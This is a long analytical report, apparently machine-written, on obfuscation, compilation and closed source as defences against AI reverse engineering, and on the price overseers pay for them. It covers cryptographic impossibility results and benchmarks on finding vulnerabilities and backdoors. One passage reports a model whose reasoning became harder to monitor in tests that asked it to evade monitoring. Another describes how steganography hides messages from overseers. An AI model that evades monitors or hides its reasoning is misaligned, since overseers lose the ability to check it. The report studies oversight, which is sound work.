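# Obfuscation as protection from AI readers and its cost to AI overseers

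## Hostile readers, overseers and the ways of hiding from them

Obfuscation means rewriting something, usually a computer program, so that it works as before but is harder to understand. Companies have long used it, along with simpler measures such as keeping source code private, to slow down rivals and attackers. AI systems now do much of the reading that skilled people used to do, and some companies and public bodies use the same measures to protect themselves from hostile AI. These measures also hinder the people and AI systems that check whether software or an AI model is safe.

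Suppose a company sells a desktop program. Its programmers write human-readable source code, a compiler turns that into machine instructions, and customers receive only the instructions. An attacker uses an AI system to search those instructions for a flaw to break in through, while a customer uses another to check them for a backdoor, a concealed way in that someone planted before the program shipped. Anything the company does to make the instructions harder for the attacker's system to read also makes them harder for the customer's system to read.

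Both kinds of reading already happen. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer had AI agents rebuild source code for the messaging app Slack and for Finder, Apple's file manager, from the shipped programs and the vendors' documentation. The rebuilt Slack ran well enough for the team to add a feature to it. Intezer also had agents rebuild the malware TinyTurla-NG, and a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions to functions in the copy. So a method that exposes a vendor's product also helps defenders analyze malware. Quesma's *Introducing BinaryAudit* presents a benchmark for a task that matters to software customers, in which AI agents must decide whether compiled programs contain backdoors without seeing the source code.

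In this report, an *artifact* is anything a reader can draw information from, including source code, a compiled program, a model's written reasoning, a message, or the numbers inside a model. A *hostile reader* is an AI system, or a person using one, that reads an artifact to attack, copy or misuse it. An *overseer* is an AI system, or a person using one, that reads an artifact to check that it is safe. A *monitor* is an overseer that does this continuously. The same model with the same tools can fill any of these roles.

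### The AI readers

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. What it has learned is stored in billions of numbers called weights, and as it runs it computes further numbers called activations. More training turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions and writes code, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude. Such a model processes source code as text and uses many of the cues a human programmer would. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to predict the output of a short Java program that counts the ways of choosing two things from three. One method in the program was named binomialCoefficient. The model recognised the name, recalled the formula and used it to compute the answer, but did little to trace the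 program's loops and branches.

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it call tools, see the results and choose its next step until it stops. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an agent that judges suspicious files. Automated tools first identify the file's type and structure. The system then maps the order in which the program's parts can run and examines the important functions, using tools such as decompilers, which turn machine instructions back into something like source code. It logs each finding in a trail that people can audit, then classifies the file as malicious or benign. Attackers and hobbyists have similar tools. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) covers a free project that connects coding agents to the standard decompilers and has over 200,000 stars on the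 code-sharing site GitHub. Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration* describes how the author's team worked through a coding agent during the qualifying round of a leading hacking contest, with the agent, rather than any team member, operating the decompiler.

A *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which overseers can read. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, the company runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. Rivals can also use reasoning traces to train their own models, a technique called distillation, so developers have a reason to keep full traces private. When OpenAI released two of Astra's proofs about gaps between prime numbers, it shared only an abridged chain of thought. Traces can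 also become harder to read without the developer intending it. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

### Legibility

*Legibility* is how easily a given reader, with given tools and budget, can work out what an artifact means or does. Calling a program illegible therefore makes little sense without specifying the reader and the budget. OpenAI tested two of its models on SRE-Bench, a set of tasks that require a model to work out a compiled program's core logic without the source. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the same tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

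EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) summarises experiments in which novices who had AI help reached expert-level comprehension of compiled programs. But the researchers rated searching for vulnerabilities as the worst use of that help, because false alarms damaged both trust and performance.

An attacker interested in a single product can pay for a model to read all of its code, but an overseer who has to check everything often cannot, even with a better model. VirusTotal (2025), a service that scans files for malware, found that a full decompilation often exceeds what even the largest models can take in at once, and is too slow and expensive for a service that handles files in bulk. It therefore gives Google's Gemini model a pruned summary of each program that covers where it starts, what it imports, its informative strings and a selection of its functions.

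Reading a program also requires access to it, though a skilled reader may infer a fair amount from the outside. Intezer's agents could take Slack's desktop program apart because anyone can download it. Slack's server software never leaves the company's machines, so the agents could only build a stand-in for it, guided by the app's network traffic and Slack's documentation.

### Five ways of hiding

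*Compilation* hides information as a side effect. A program can run without comments or most of the names that programmers choose, so the compiled version can omit them. In a *stripped binary*, the vendor has also removed the remaining names and debugging information. A decompiler can recover something like source code, but it has to make up labels, which Quesma notes are meaningless to a reader.

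*Obfuscation* is the deliberate rewriting of an artifact so that it works as before but is harder to understand. Vendors use it, as *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) puts it, to "conceal proprietary logic and raise the cost of reverse engineering". The Java program above is a small example. The researchers used a tool to rename its variables, add code that does nothing and change its control flow. The new version printed the same result, but a model could no longer rely on a revealing name to work out that result.

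*Encryption* transforms an artifact so that only the holder of a secret key can recover it. It works very well for stored files and messages in transit. A program that runs on the customer's own machine is harder to protect, because the machine must decrypt the instructions before executing them. If the key is inside the program, a patient reader can find it, or can wait until the program has used it and then read the decrypted instructions. In *Defeating AI-Assisted Reverse Engineering*, Quarkslab, a security firm that develops such protections, calls a program that holds everything it needs to produce its own secrets "broken by design".

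*Steganography* hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that others do not notice it. An old example is a letter about the weather in which the first letters of the lines spell a name. An overseer can see that an encrypted file holds a secret, but has no reason to suspect a file in which a message is hidden well.

*Withholding* means not releasing the artifact. Pumfleet explained in *Cal.com is going closed source* in April 2026 that the scheduling company would stop publishing its production code because anyone could now use AI to scan it systematically for flaws. In May, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, made its source code private by default for a similar reason. Most commercial software combines methods, since the vendor withholds the source and ships a compiled program, which it may also obfuscate.

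| Practice | What it hides | From whom | Key | Who can still read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Names, comments and the layout of the source | Anyone who has only the program | None | The vendor, from its source code |
| Obfuscation | How the artifact works | Anyone who has only the rewritten version | None | The author, from the original |
| Encryption | The whole content | Anyone without the key | Yes | Every holder of the key |
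| Steganography | That there is a message at all | Anyone who does not know where or how to look | Sometimes | The intended recipient |
| Withholding | The artifact itself, or all but a summary | Everyone outside the owner's circle | None | The owner, and anyone it chooses to show |

In the last column, a *readable copy* is a version of a hidden artifact that chosen parties can still read. In every row, someone can still read the artifact. Whether an overseer can read it depends on what the owner arranges and on whether the owner is the one who needs oversight.

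### Kerckhoffs's principle and the defence of delay

Cryptographers have a standard for judging such measures. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch-born linguist Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The modern form of *Kerckhoffs's principle* is that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A key is more practical to keep secret than the design of a product with a million users, because a key is short, few people need to hold it, and its owner can replace it after a leak.

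Good encryption meets this standard. Compilation and ordinary obfuscation have no key, so a reader with enough skill and patience can in principle work out everything that remains. Cryptographers have proved both encouraging and discouraging results about whether any form of obfuscation could do better. Withholding makes the entire artifact the secret, so one leaked copy permanently ends the protection. The UK's Government Digital Service noted in its May 2026 guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, that other people have often copied public code long before its owner makes it private.

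The usual reply is that obscurity delays attackers. Elastic Security Labs says that obfuscating a program takes far less time than undoing the obfuscation. Quarkslab concedes that obfuscation "is not security" but calls it "a great cost multiplier". The Government Digital Service, which argues for keeping code open, partly agrees. It says that hiding source code usually changes how long an attacker takes to find a weakness, but has little to do with whether the weakness exists. NHS England explicitly appealed to delay. In Open Source For You's *Open Source Policy Reversal At NHS England Amid AI Driven Security Push*, a spokesperson described the restriction as temporary while the organisation assessed what new AI models could do.

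Delaying an attacker helps only if something else happens first, such as the vendor fixing the flaw, the secret going stale, or the attacker running out of money and picking another target. When Quarkslab tested AI agents on protected programs, it decided to count a protection as successful if an agent used up 80 minutes without an answer. It had seen that agents took around 45 minutes on average to recover hidden text from protected code. A determined attacker would presumably wait longer than 80 minutes. Quarkslab also observes that AI changes the attacker's throughput, since agents can work in parallel and overnight, which is a problem for the multiplier defence. Suppose a protection makes reading take ten times as much effort. If AI has meanwhile cut the effort of reading a hundredfold, the attacker still needs only a tenth of the original effort.

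### The case for obfuscation in three premises

Intezer's advice to vendors, after its agents had rebuilt Slack, was to use encryptors and obfuscators because they "raise the bar" for AI agents. Advice of this kind rests on three premises, which its supporters rarely spell out:

1. Hostile AIs do harm by reading the artifact.
2. Hiding the artifact raises their cost enough, and for long enough, to prevent much of that harm.
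3. Overseers keep a readable copy, or can manage without one.

The case for obfuscation fails if any of its premises fails. It can also hold for one artifact and fail for another, so a good argument for encrypting a file of passwords does not support hiding a model's reasoning.

The easiest of these claims to support is that reading leads to harm. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reverse-engineered components of an up-to-date phone and found a flaw that let an app with permission only to read text messages alter or delete them. It is less clear how much of the total harm comes about this way. The Government Digital Service holds that the main driver of risk is weaknesses that nobody fixes quickly, and that attackers can find many of them by probing a running service. Hiding the file doesn't stop attackers who work this way, because they never open it.

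AI progress weakens the premise about cost the most. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* grants that flaws are easier to find in source code, and so expects open-source software to be the main target, but predicts that AI tools will soon find flaws in a shipped product without the source. Astra's score on SRE-Bench suggests that AI already has much of the skill this takes. Intezer did not publish the time or money its rebuilds took, so they show that a reader can get through, but not that doing so takes little time or money. NHS England did not offer figures either. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) objects that NHS England published no threat model, and that there is no evidence the closures took any meaningful advantage away from attackers.

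People who recommend hiding give the premise about overseers the least attention, and the NHS case shows why it deserves more. In *Public code does not stay public by itself*, written for a group that campaigns for free software, Näder (2026) reported that by November 2026 four NHS-related organisations had withdrawn about a third of their repositories from public view. The withdrawn repositories included code for vaccination and screening services and for producing health statistics. Outside researchers, and any AI they might have used, can no longer read this code, though staff still can.

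The loss can be large. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) recounts how the maintainer of radare2, an open-source tool of over a million lines, signed up for a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Two weeks later, 372 vulnerability reports arrived, each with steps to reproduce the flaw, and the maintainer found no false positives. That service depends on having the source. *AI Is Open Source's Big Moment* (FOSS Force, 2026) argues that even when an AI finds a flaw in the compiled file of a closed program, users may have no practical way to repair it without the source, though the article's author helped found a group that keeps Linux source code available.

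Overseers without a copy may miss many malicious programs. Microsoft's agent caught 83% of the malicious files in a public collection of Windows drivers, but only 26% in a harder set of nearly 4,000 files that its other automated tools had failed to classify. Microsoft considers protections against reverse engineering weak evidence either way because harmless software uses them too, so an overseer cannot treat a program as dangerous just because it is hard to read.

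The premises about cost and about overseers are also in tension. If AI overseers become good enough to check an obfuscated program without its source, hostile readers with similar models can presumably read it too, and obfuscation no longer adds much to their costs. Obfuscation that does stop hostile readers probably also stops overseers who start from the same file. An overseer might get around this with a stronger model or more money, but VirusTotal's experience with bulk scanning suggests otherwise. A more dependable solution is to give the overseer something the attacker lacks, either a key or a readable copy. The case for obfuscation therefore depends heavily on whether the owner will share one and can keep it from leaking.

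## What cryptography proves about hiding a program

Quarkslab treats obfuscation as a way to multiply the effort of reading a program, which is a modest goal. Kerckhoffs's principle sets a much higher standard for encryption, and since about 2000 cryptographers have tried to find out whether obfuscation can meet a similar one. Their definitions cover every reader with a feasible amount of computing time, whatever its methods, so a proof would apply to human experts, future AI systems, and any overseer who has only the obfuscated file.

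### Virtual black-box obfuscation

A black box is a program that people can use but whose code they can't read, such as one that runs on a company's server. *Virtual black-box obfuscation* would give a reader the program's complete code but reveal nothing the reader couldn't learn by sending inputs to that server and looking at the outputs.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, studied this ideal formally. An obfuscator O takes a program P and returns a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most moderately larger and slower. The security condition compares two parties. One is a reader A, who has the code of O(P) and answers some yes-or-no question about the program. The other is a simulator S, who can only submit inputs to P and see the outputs. For every efficient A there must be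 an efficient S such that, for every program P, the difference

|Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] − Pr[S with query access to P = yes]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the secrets, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. If a simulator can always match the reader's answers this closely, having the code gave the reader no real advantage.

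### The impossibility proof

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their proof uses two small programs that share two random secrets, α and β, each k bits long:

- C returns β if its input is α, and a string of zeros on any other input.
- D takes a program as its input. It runs that program on α for a limited number of steps, then returns 1 if the result is β and 0 if it is not.

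A reader who receives obfuscated versions of C and D can run the obfuscated D on the obfuscated C without understanding either. Obfuscation preserves what programs do, so C still turns α into β, and D still checks for this and outputs 1. If C is replaced by Z, a program that returns zeros on every input, the same procedure gives 0. A reader with the code can therefore always tell C from Z.

Someone who can only send queries cannot tell the two cases apart. C and Z behave differently on only one input, α, and the only way to find it is to guess. Querying D doesn't help, because it returns 0 for any program that doesn't turn α into β, and writing one that does also takes a lucky guess. If k is 128, a trillion guesses have about a one in 3 × 10^26 chance of finding α. The simulator therefore gives almost the same answers in both cases while the reader's answers differ, which violates the definition.

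Barak and colleagues made the proof general in two ways. They combined C and D into a single program, with an extra input bit to choose between them, so the result does not depend on anyone releasing a matching pair. They also handled the case where the obfuscated C is too large for D to take as input. In that version of the proof, the reader runs C one logic gate at a time on an encrypted copy of α, which the other half of the program supplies and helps to process.

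The leak can also be much bigger than one yes-or-no answer. Barak and colleagues constructed programs whose original source code a reader can efficiently reconstruct from any working version, however scrambled, but not from queries alone.

The proof works because code is a short description of the function at every point, whereas each query gives its value at only one. A reader can pass that description to another program, as the reader above passes C to D. Intezer's agents had a similar advantage when working with Slack's desktop program rather than its server software.

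These programs are contrived, and no vendor sells anything like D, but the theorem still rules out a universal obfuscator. A company that promises to hide any program completely is therefore wrong. The theorem leaves open whether some particular program, or even a large class of useful ones, can be hidden perfectly. A company that promises only to hide a particular calculation may be right, but it needs a separate proof.

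### Point functions and stored passwords

Such proofs exist for a few simple kinds of program. Goldwasser and Rothblum's *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007) describes the known positive results as covering very specific families. One of these is the *point function*, which returns 1 on a single secret input and 0 on everything else.

A password check is a point function, and well-run websites already obfuscate it. The site stores a hash instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who steals the hash and the checking code has the entire program, but can only use it to try one guess after another, which anyone could do on the login page. The simplest proof of this assumes the hash function is perfectly random,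 which no real hash function is.

The guarantee is only as strong as the password. A login page can lock an account after ten wrong guesses, but a thief with the stored hash can try billions. The black-box definition does not count this as a leak because it puts no such limit on the simulator. Obfuscation cannot restore the limit either. Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, notes in the explainer *Obfuscation* that an obfuscated program cannot prevent itself from being copied. A thief who has used up ten attempts can start again with a fresh copy.

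In the impossibility proof, C is a point function, except that it returns β instead of 1. The impossibility comes from D, which contains the same secrets as C. Cryptographers have shown that an obfuscated point function stays safe when the reader also has information independent of the secret, but D depends on it. An overseer has as much trouble as the thief finding the input that an obfuscated point function accepts. Researchers have proved related theorems about backdoors in AI models.

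### Indistinguishability obfuscation

After the 2001 result, cryptographers turned to a weaker goal that the impossibility proof does not rule out. An *indistinguishability obfuscator*, usually written iO, is an efficient randomised procedure with two properties:

1. For every program P and every input x, iO(P) gives the same output on x as P does.
2. For any two programs P and Q of the same size that give the same output on every input, and for any efficient reader A, the difference |Pr[A(iO(P)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(Q)) = 1]| is negligible.

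Formally, the programs are circuits, networks of logic gates with a fixed number of inputs. Suppose two programs count the ways of choosing two things from n, one with the formula n(n − 1)/2 and the other by looping through all the pairs. If someone padded them to the same size and obfuscated them, nobody could tell which was which. A reader could still run either program and discover that it counts pairs.

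Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that this promise carries no intuitive guarantee of hiding information. They illustrate this with a very slow obfuscator, proposed by Barak and colleagues, that finds and publishes a small program computing the same function as the original. Equivalent originals lead to the same published program, so the obfuscator satisfies the definition perfectly. But the small program may be easier to understand than the vendor's original.

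Even so, indistinguishability can protect a secret if an equivalent program exists that does not contain it. Suppose a careless programmer writes a check that compares the input with a random password w. A careful programmer stores only f(w), where f is a function that is hard to reverse and never gives two inputs the same output, and compares it with f of the input. Both checks accept exactly the same input, so (again after padding) their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. Any method that extracts w from the obfuscated careless check must also work on the obfuscated careful one, because otherwise its failure would tell them apart. But extracting w from the careful check means reversing f, which is assumed to be hard, so the obfuscated careless check also hides w.

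Goldwasser and Rothblum generalised this idea as *best-possible obfuscation*, in which the obfuscated program leaks no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. They showed that for efficient obfuscators this is equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation. A vendor using one would hide as much as any program of similar size could, but might not know how much that is.

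### What it rests on and how slow it is

For years nobody could build an indistinguishability obfuscator on solid foundations. Several candidates relied on new objects called multilinear maps, and other researchers found attacks on them. Jain, Lin and Sahai changed this with *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020). They built one from four assumptions, which are unproved statements that certain problems are hard:

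- *Learning with errors*: it is hard to recover a secret list of numbers from many linear equations when every answer is slightly off.
- *Learning parity with noise*, over a large prime field: the same task is hard when most of the answers are exact but a small random fraction are completely wrong.
- *A very simple pseudorandom generator*: some function stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) bits that look random, for a constant τ above zero, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
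- *The SXDH assumption*: in certain pairs of algebraic groups, a reader who sees disguised versions of two numbers cannot tell a disguised version of their product from a disguised random number. This has to hold within each group, even though anyone can multiply a disguised number from one group by a disguised number from the other.

Their proof requires all four assumptions to be *subexponentially* secure. Roughly, this means attacks must fail even with a running time of 2^(λ^c) for some constant c > 0, where λ is the security parameter, which sets how hard the scheme should be to break. The three researchers later removed learning with errors from the list of assumptions.

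The construction proves that such obfuscation can exist, but nobody could use it to ship software. Vitalik explains the usual way to build one. A table listing the output for every possible input hides a program's code completely, because it contains only answers, but a program with a 64-bit input would need 2^64 rows. Cryptographers look for an obfuscation slightly smaller than that table. They then combine it with *functional encryption*, in which a special key reveals the result of one calculation on encrypted data and nothing else about the data, to reduce the size to something manageable. This requires running several layers of encryption inside one another and repeating the process for each bit of the input.

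Vitalik puts the running time above λ^10, where λ is normally 100 or 120. With λ at 100, that is 10^20 steps, which would take a machine performing a billion steps a second about 3,000 years. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), Vitalik describes the full running time as longer than the lifetime of the universe.

That second article covers Diamond iO, a faster design that is still infeasible, though Vitalik thinks it may be a few optimisations away from some uses. The design depends on newer, less tested assumptions, and there is good reason to be wary of them. *Praxis* (2026) covers a related tool called witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a chosen puzzle can open it. The paper notes that some lattice-based candidates for witness encryption rest on an assumption called evasive LWE, and that researchers have already found counterexamples to it.

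### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a famous assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each have three terms. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm needs only about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)). The algorithm works for any fixed clause length, but it gives nothing new for other well-known hard problems such as Subset Sum. Anthropic published its own refutation. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that many results that relied on the hypothesis survive in a slightly weaker form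 under an older hypothesis, which the new algorithms do not contradict.

As of early December 2026, cryptographers do not appear to have published an analysis of whether the refutation affects the assumptions behind indistinguishability obfuscation. They have published work on two neighbouring problems:

- *Elliptic curves.* Much of today's encryption depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem on these curves. According to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, researchers in Bochum built on the refutation to solve it in expected time 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))) for curves over b-bit prime fields. The best general methods had needed exponential time. The researchers gave no concrete cost for P-256, a widely used curve, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key this way.
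- *Learning with errors.* Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive attacks on structured versions of the problem. The attacks are subexponential for some ranges of noise, if a theorem stated in the earlier preprints holds. Smart presents the work as a derivation for mathematicians to review and does not claim a practical attack.

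Neither result is about obfuscation. *Praxis*, which appeared in November, still describes obfuscation as something that "exists under well-founded assumptions".

### What this leaves for commercial tools

The obfuscators that companies buy have no such proof. Vitalik compares them to the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter of a message by a fixed number of places, and says that such obfuscation "regularly gets broken". They are useful because they make a program take more work to read. Researchers can measure that extra work only by testing, and results from one year's AI models may not hold for the next year's.

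Even a perfect obfuscator could not protect every secret. If a program contains everything it needs to produce a hidden message and eventually displays it, anyone can run the program and read the message. Virtual black-box obfuscation would not prevent this, because it hides only what the outputs do not reveal. If the program displays the message only after a long calculation, the reader just has to wait or find a shortcut. This is the general reason Quarkslab called such programs "broken by design".

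A sufficiently strong obfuscator might hide a key that a program uses but never outputs, such as one for signing documents, because the signatures alone do not reveal the key. With ordinary commercial protection, a patient reader can still recover the key or something equivalent to it. A vendor that needs the key to stay secret therefore has to keep an essential part of it outside the program, such as in a password that only the user knows or on a server that the vendor controls.

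## Compilation and closed source against AI bug-finders

Most software vendors protect their programs only by keeping the source code private and shipping a compiled version, whose machine instructions few people can read well. AI systems can now do much of that reading, which weakens the protection. Some organisations that used to publish their source have stopped because AI systems can read source too. But vendors gain less from keeping source private as AI gets better at reading compiled programs.

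### What compiling removes

Here is a five-line function in the language C that decides whether a customer may cancel an order:

```c
/* Consumers may cancel up to and including day 14. */
bool can_cancel(int days_since_order, bool is_business) {
    if (is_business) return false;
    return days_since_order < 14;
}
```

A compiler turns this into a short string of bytes. A *disassembler* translates the bytes into named machine instructions, one at a time. For this function they might be:

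```
        xor   eax, eax
        test  sil, sil
        jne   loc_1
        cmp   edi, 13
        setle al
loc_1:  ret
```

In words, the processor sets the answer to 0 and skips to the end if the second input is anything but 0. Otherwise it changes the answer to 1 if the first input is at most 13. A decompiler goes further and might produce this:

```c
int FUN_00101139(int param_1, char param_2) {
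    return param_2 == 0 && param_1 <= 13;
}
```

The comment and the original names are gone, and the decompiler has generated new labels. It can detect that the second input takes up one byte, but not that the programmer meant it as true or false. "Less than 14" has become "at most 13", which is equivalent for whole numbers. The behaviour is intact, because the program would not work otherwise.

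That behaviour includes a mistake. According to the comment, customers may cancel on day 14, but the code does not let them. Anyone with the source can spot the contradiction. Compilation removes the comment, so a reader of the compiled version sees a cut-off at 13 and has no reason to expect 14.

This matters much less for memory errors than for logic bugs, where the code does something other than what its designers intended. If a program writes past the end of a block of memory, a reader can tell that something is wrong without any comments. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard tools confirm such memory errors almost perfectly. Logic bugs are harder to confirm, even with the source.

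Compiling a large program removes more than names. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) lists what a reader of Windows components has to work out, including how the program arranges its data in memory and how its types relate. Often the reader must also work out which function an instruction calls, because the compiled code gives only a position in a table of addresses. The paper shows a decompiled function from the Windows print service. The function's name survived, but a shared piece of memory appears only as a numbered offset. A reader who doesn't know what the memory was for can still see that the function frees it and allocates a replacement without a lock, so two requests that arrive together can free it twice.

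Decompiled code rarely matches the original. *REBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for recovering names and types, notes that decompilers often produce a different number of variables than the source had. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) tested whether decompiled C programs compile again, and only 13.9% of about 19,600 did. About 18% of the programs from each of ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 compiled, while the raw output of Ghidra, a widely used free decompiler, failed all 213 times.

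Less common languages may be even harder to decompile. In *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered working source for four of 175 tasks in Dart, a language used mostly for phone apps, with ten tries at each task. This result is for one model in one configuration, so it does not show the limit of what AI can do.

However, an attacker can use a rough version of the source even if it doesn't compile. It only needs to reveal a likely flaw, which the attacker can then test on the real program.

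### What AI finds in closed programs

Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in closed-source software. The company announced the model in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model wrote plausible source code from a stripped binary. The researchers then gave it both the code and the binary, asked it to look for vulnerabilities, and told it to check its ideas against the binary. They ran the agent many times, as they did with open-source projects, where each copy focused on a different file and a final agent filtered out trivial reports.

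They found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some let an attacker crash servers remotely, some gave full control of smartphones, and others let an ordinary user of a desktop computer take it over. The vendors had not yet fixed any of them, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic hashes of two of the reports so that it can later prove it already had them. Until then, outsiders have to take the findings largely on trust.

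Anthropic did not say how many closed programs it tried or what those searches cost, but it did give costs for open-source targets. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Having to reconstruct a closed program's source first must add to the cost.

Lee and colleagues built an agent called Slyp, with tools for decompiling and debugging, and compared it with ordinary coding agents on 20 Windows components that contain 64 vulnerable functions. Slyp found all 64, OpenAI's Codex found 61, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49. The best conventional analysis tool found at most 35 and raised many false alarms.

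In 67.5% of cases, Slyp proved that a flaw was real by making the program crash. The ordinary agents never managed this, though they became competitive once the researchers gave them Slyp's tools. Slyp has also found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows, for which its university team has received $203,000 in rewards. Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, but in this case that did little to stop the team.

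Overseers have a harder task than attackers, who can use any flaw they find. Someone checking a program for a backdoor has to find that particular backdoor, and must also avoid flagging programs that have none. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports results for the BinaryAudit benchmark, for which Quesma planted backdoors in web servers, proxies and similar software and gave AI agents a decompiler.

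The best models found 49% of the backdoors. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also wrongly flagged 17% of the clean programs, while a version of GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. These scores are dated, since the newest models in the ranking come from early 2026. The best result rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench suggest that current models would do considerably better.

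Carlini and colleagues expect, based on their work on exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system), that defences whose value "comes primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" will become considerably weaker. A hard barrier stops an attack unless the attacker has a further flaw to use, whereas friction only makes the attack tedious. Friction will protect less because a model running at scale gets through tedious steps quickly.

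They count randomising the location of an operating system's core in memory as a hard barrier, although Mythos Preview got past it when it had a second flaw to exploit. Compilation clearly belongs with the defences that rely on friction, because it has no key, though they were not writing about closed source.

### How much the source still helps

None of these tests compares the same program with and without its source. Three others do, all on websites or other network services. In those three, an agent without the source doesn't have the compiled program either, and can learn only from the service's responses to its requests.

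In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) built 20 small services, each with one deliberate flaw, and ran AI agents against them 600 times. Agents that could read the source code found the flaw and proved it in 67.0% of runs, compared with 32.7% for agents that could not.

Without the source, three agents working separately did 20.0 percentage points better than one agent, compared with only 6.7 points better with the source. An attacker can therefore make up for some of the missing source by running more agents, which is cheap, since the whole experiment cost $40.88 in model fees. However, the services were tiny, and the models were older ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.

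The best evidence on real software comes from *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 132 real flaws in the rules of open-source applications. They are similar to the cancellation bug above but have security consequences. One was in Graylog, a program for managing logs. Users were supposed to create access tokens only for themselves, but the server checked the requester's permissions and not the name on the token, so an ordinary user could obtain an administrator's token. Someone reading the code can see whose permissions the server checks, while an attacker without it has to think of requesting a token in someone else's name.

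Each agent had one attempt at each flaw in each condition, limited to 20 minutes and $5. The table gives the share of flaws found.

| Model | Running service only | Running service and source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% |
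| All six | 11.11% | 18.06% |

Every model scored higher with the source code. GPT-5.4 more than doubled its score, while Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the six, improved by about a third. Together, the six models missed 69 of the 132 flaws both with and without the source code.

More time and money helped little with difficult flaws. In an extra experiment with larger budgets, only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded. Five of those 8 were without the source, but 8 successes are too few to show much. The 160 attempts include 20 with GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, which has no score here because the results list all 20 as blocked.

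Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports a comparison by XBOW, a company that sells automated attacks on live websites as a security test. XBOW tested the models on old versions of open-source web applications with known flaws. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 without the source code and 55% fewer when both models had it, so the stronger model gained more from the source.

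Ziegler also tested the model with the source code but no live site. It did worse than with the live site but no source, even though the code alone was enough to reveal every flaw in the set. It did best with both. XBOW has a commercial interest in the finding that losing the live site hurts more, but the finding is credible because many weaknesses come from how people configure and combine software, and an agent with a live site can check its guesses.

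Tests on open-source applications may overstate how well AI attackers do without source code, because the models could have learned about the applications in training. Yang and colleagues guarded against this by disguising each application's name and other identifying details. When they restored those details for 20 of the flaws, the share found rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. Recognising the software helped at least as much as reading its source had in the main test. If an organisation closes its code after years of publishing it, AI models may already have learned a lot about the software.

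### Cal.com and NHS England close their code

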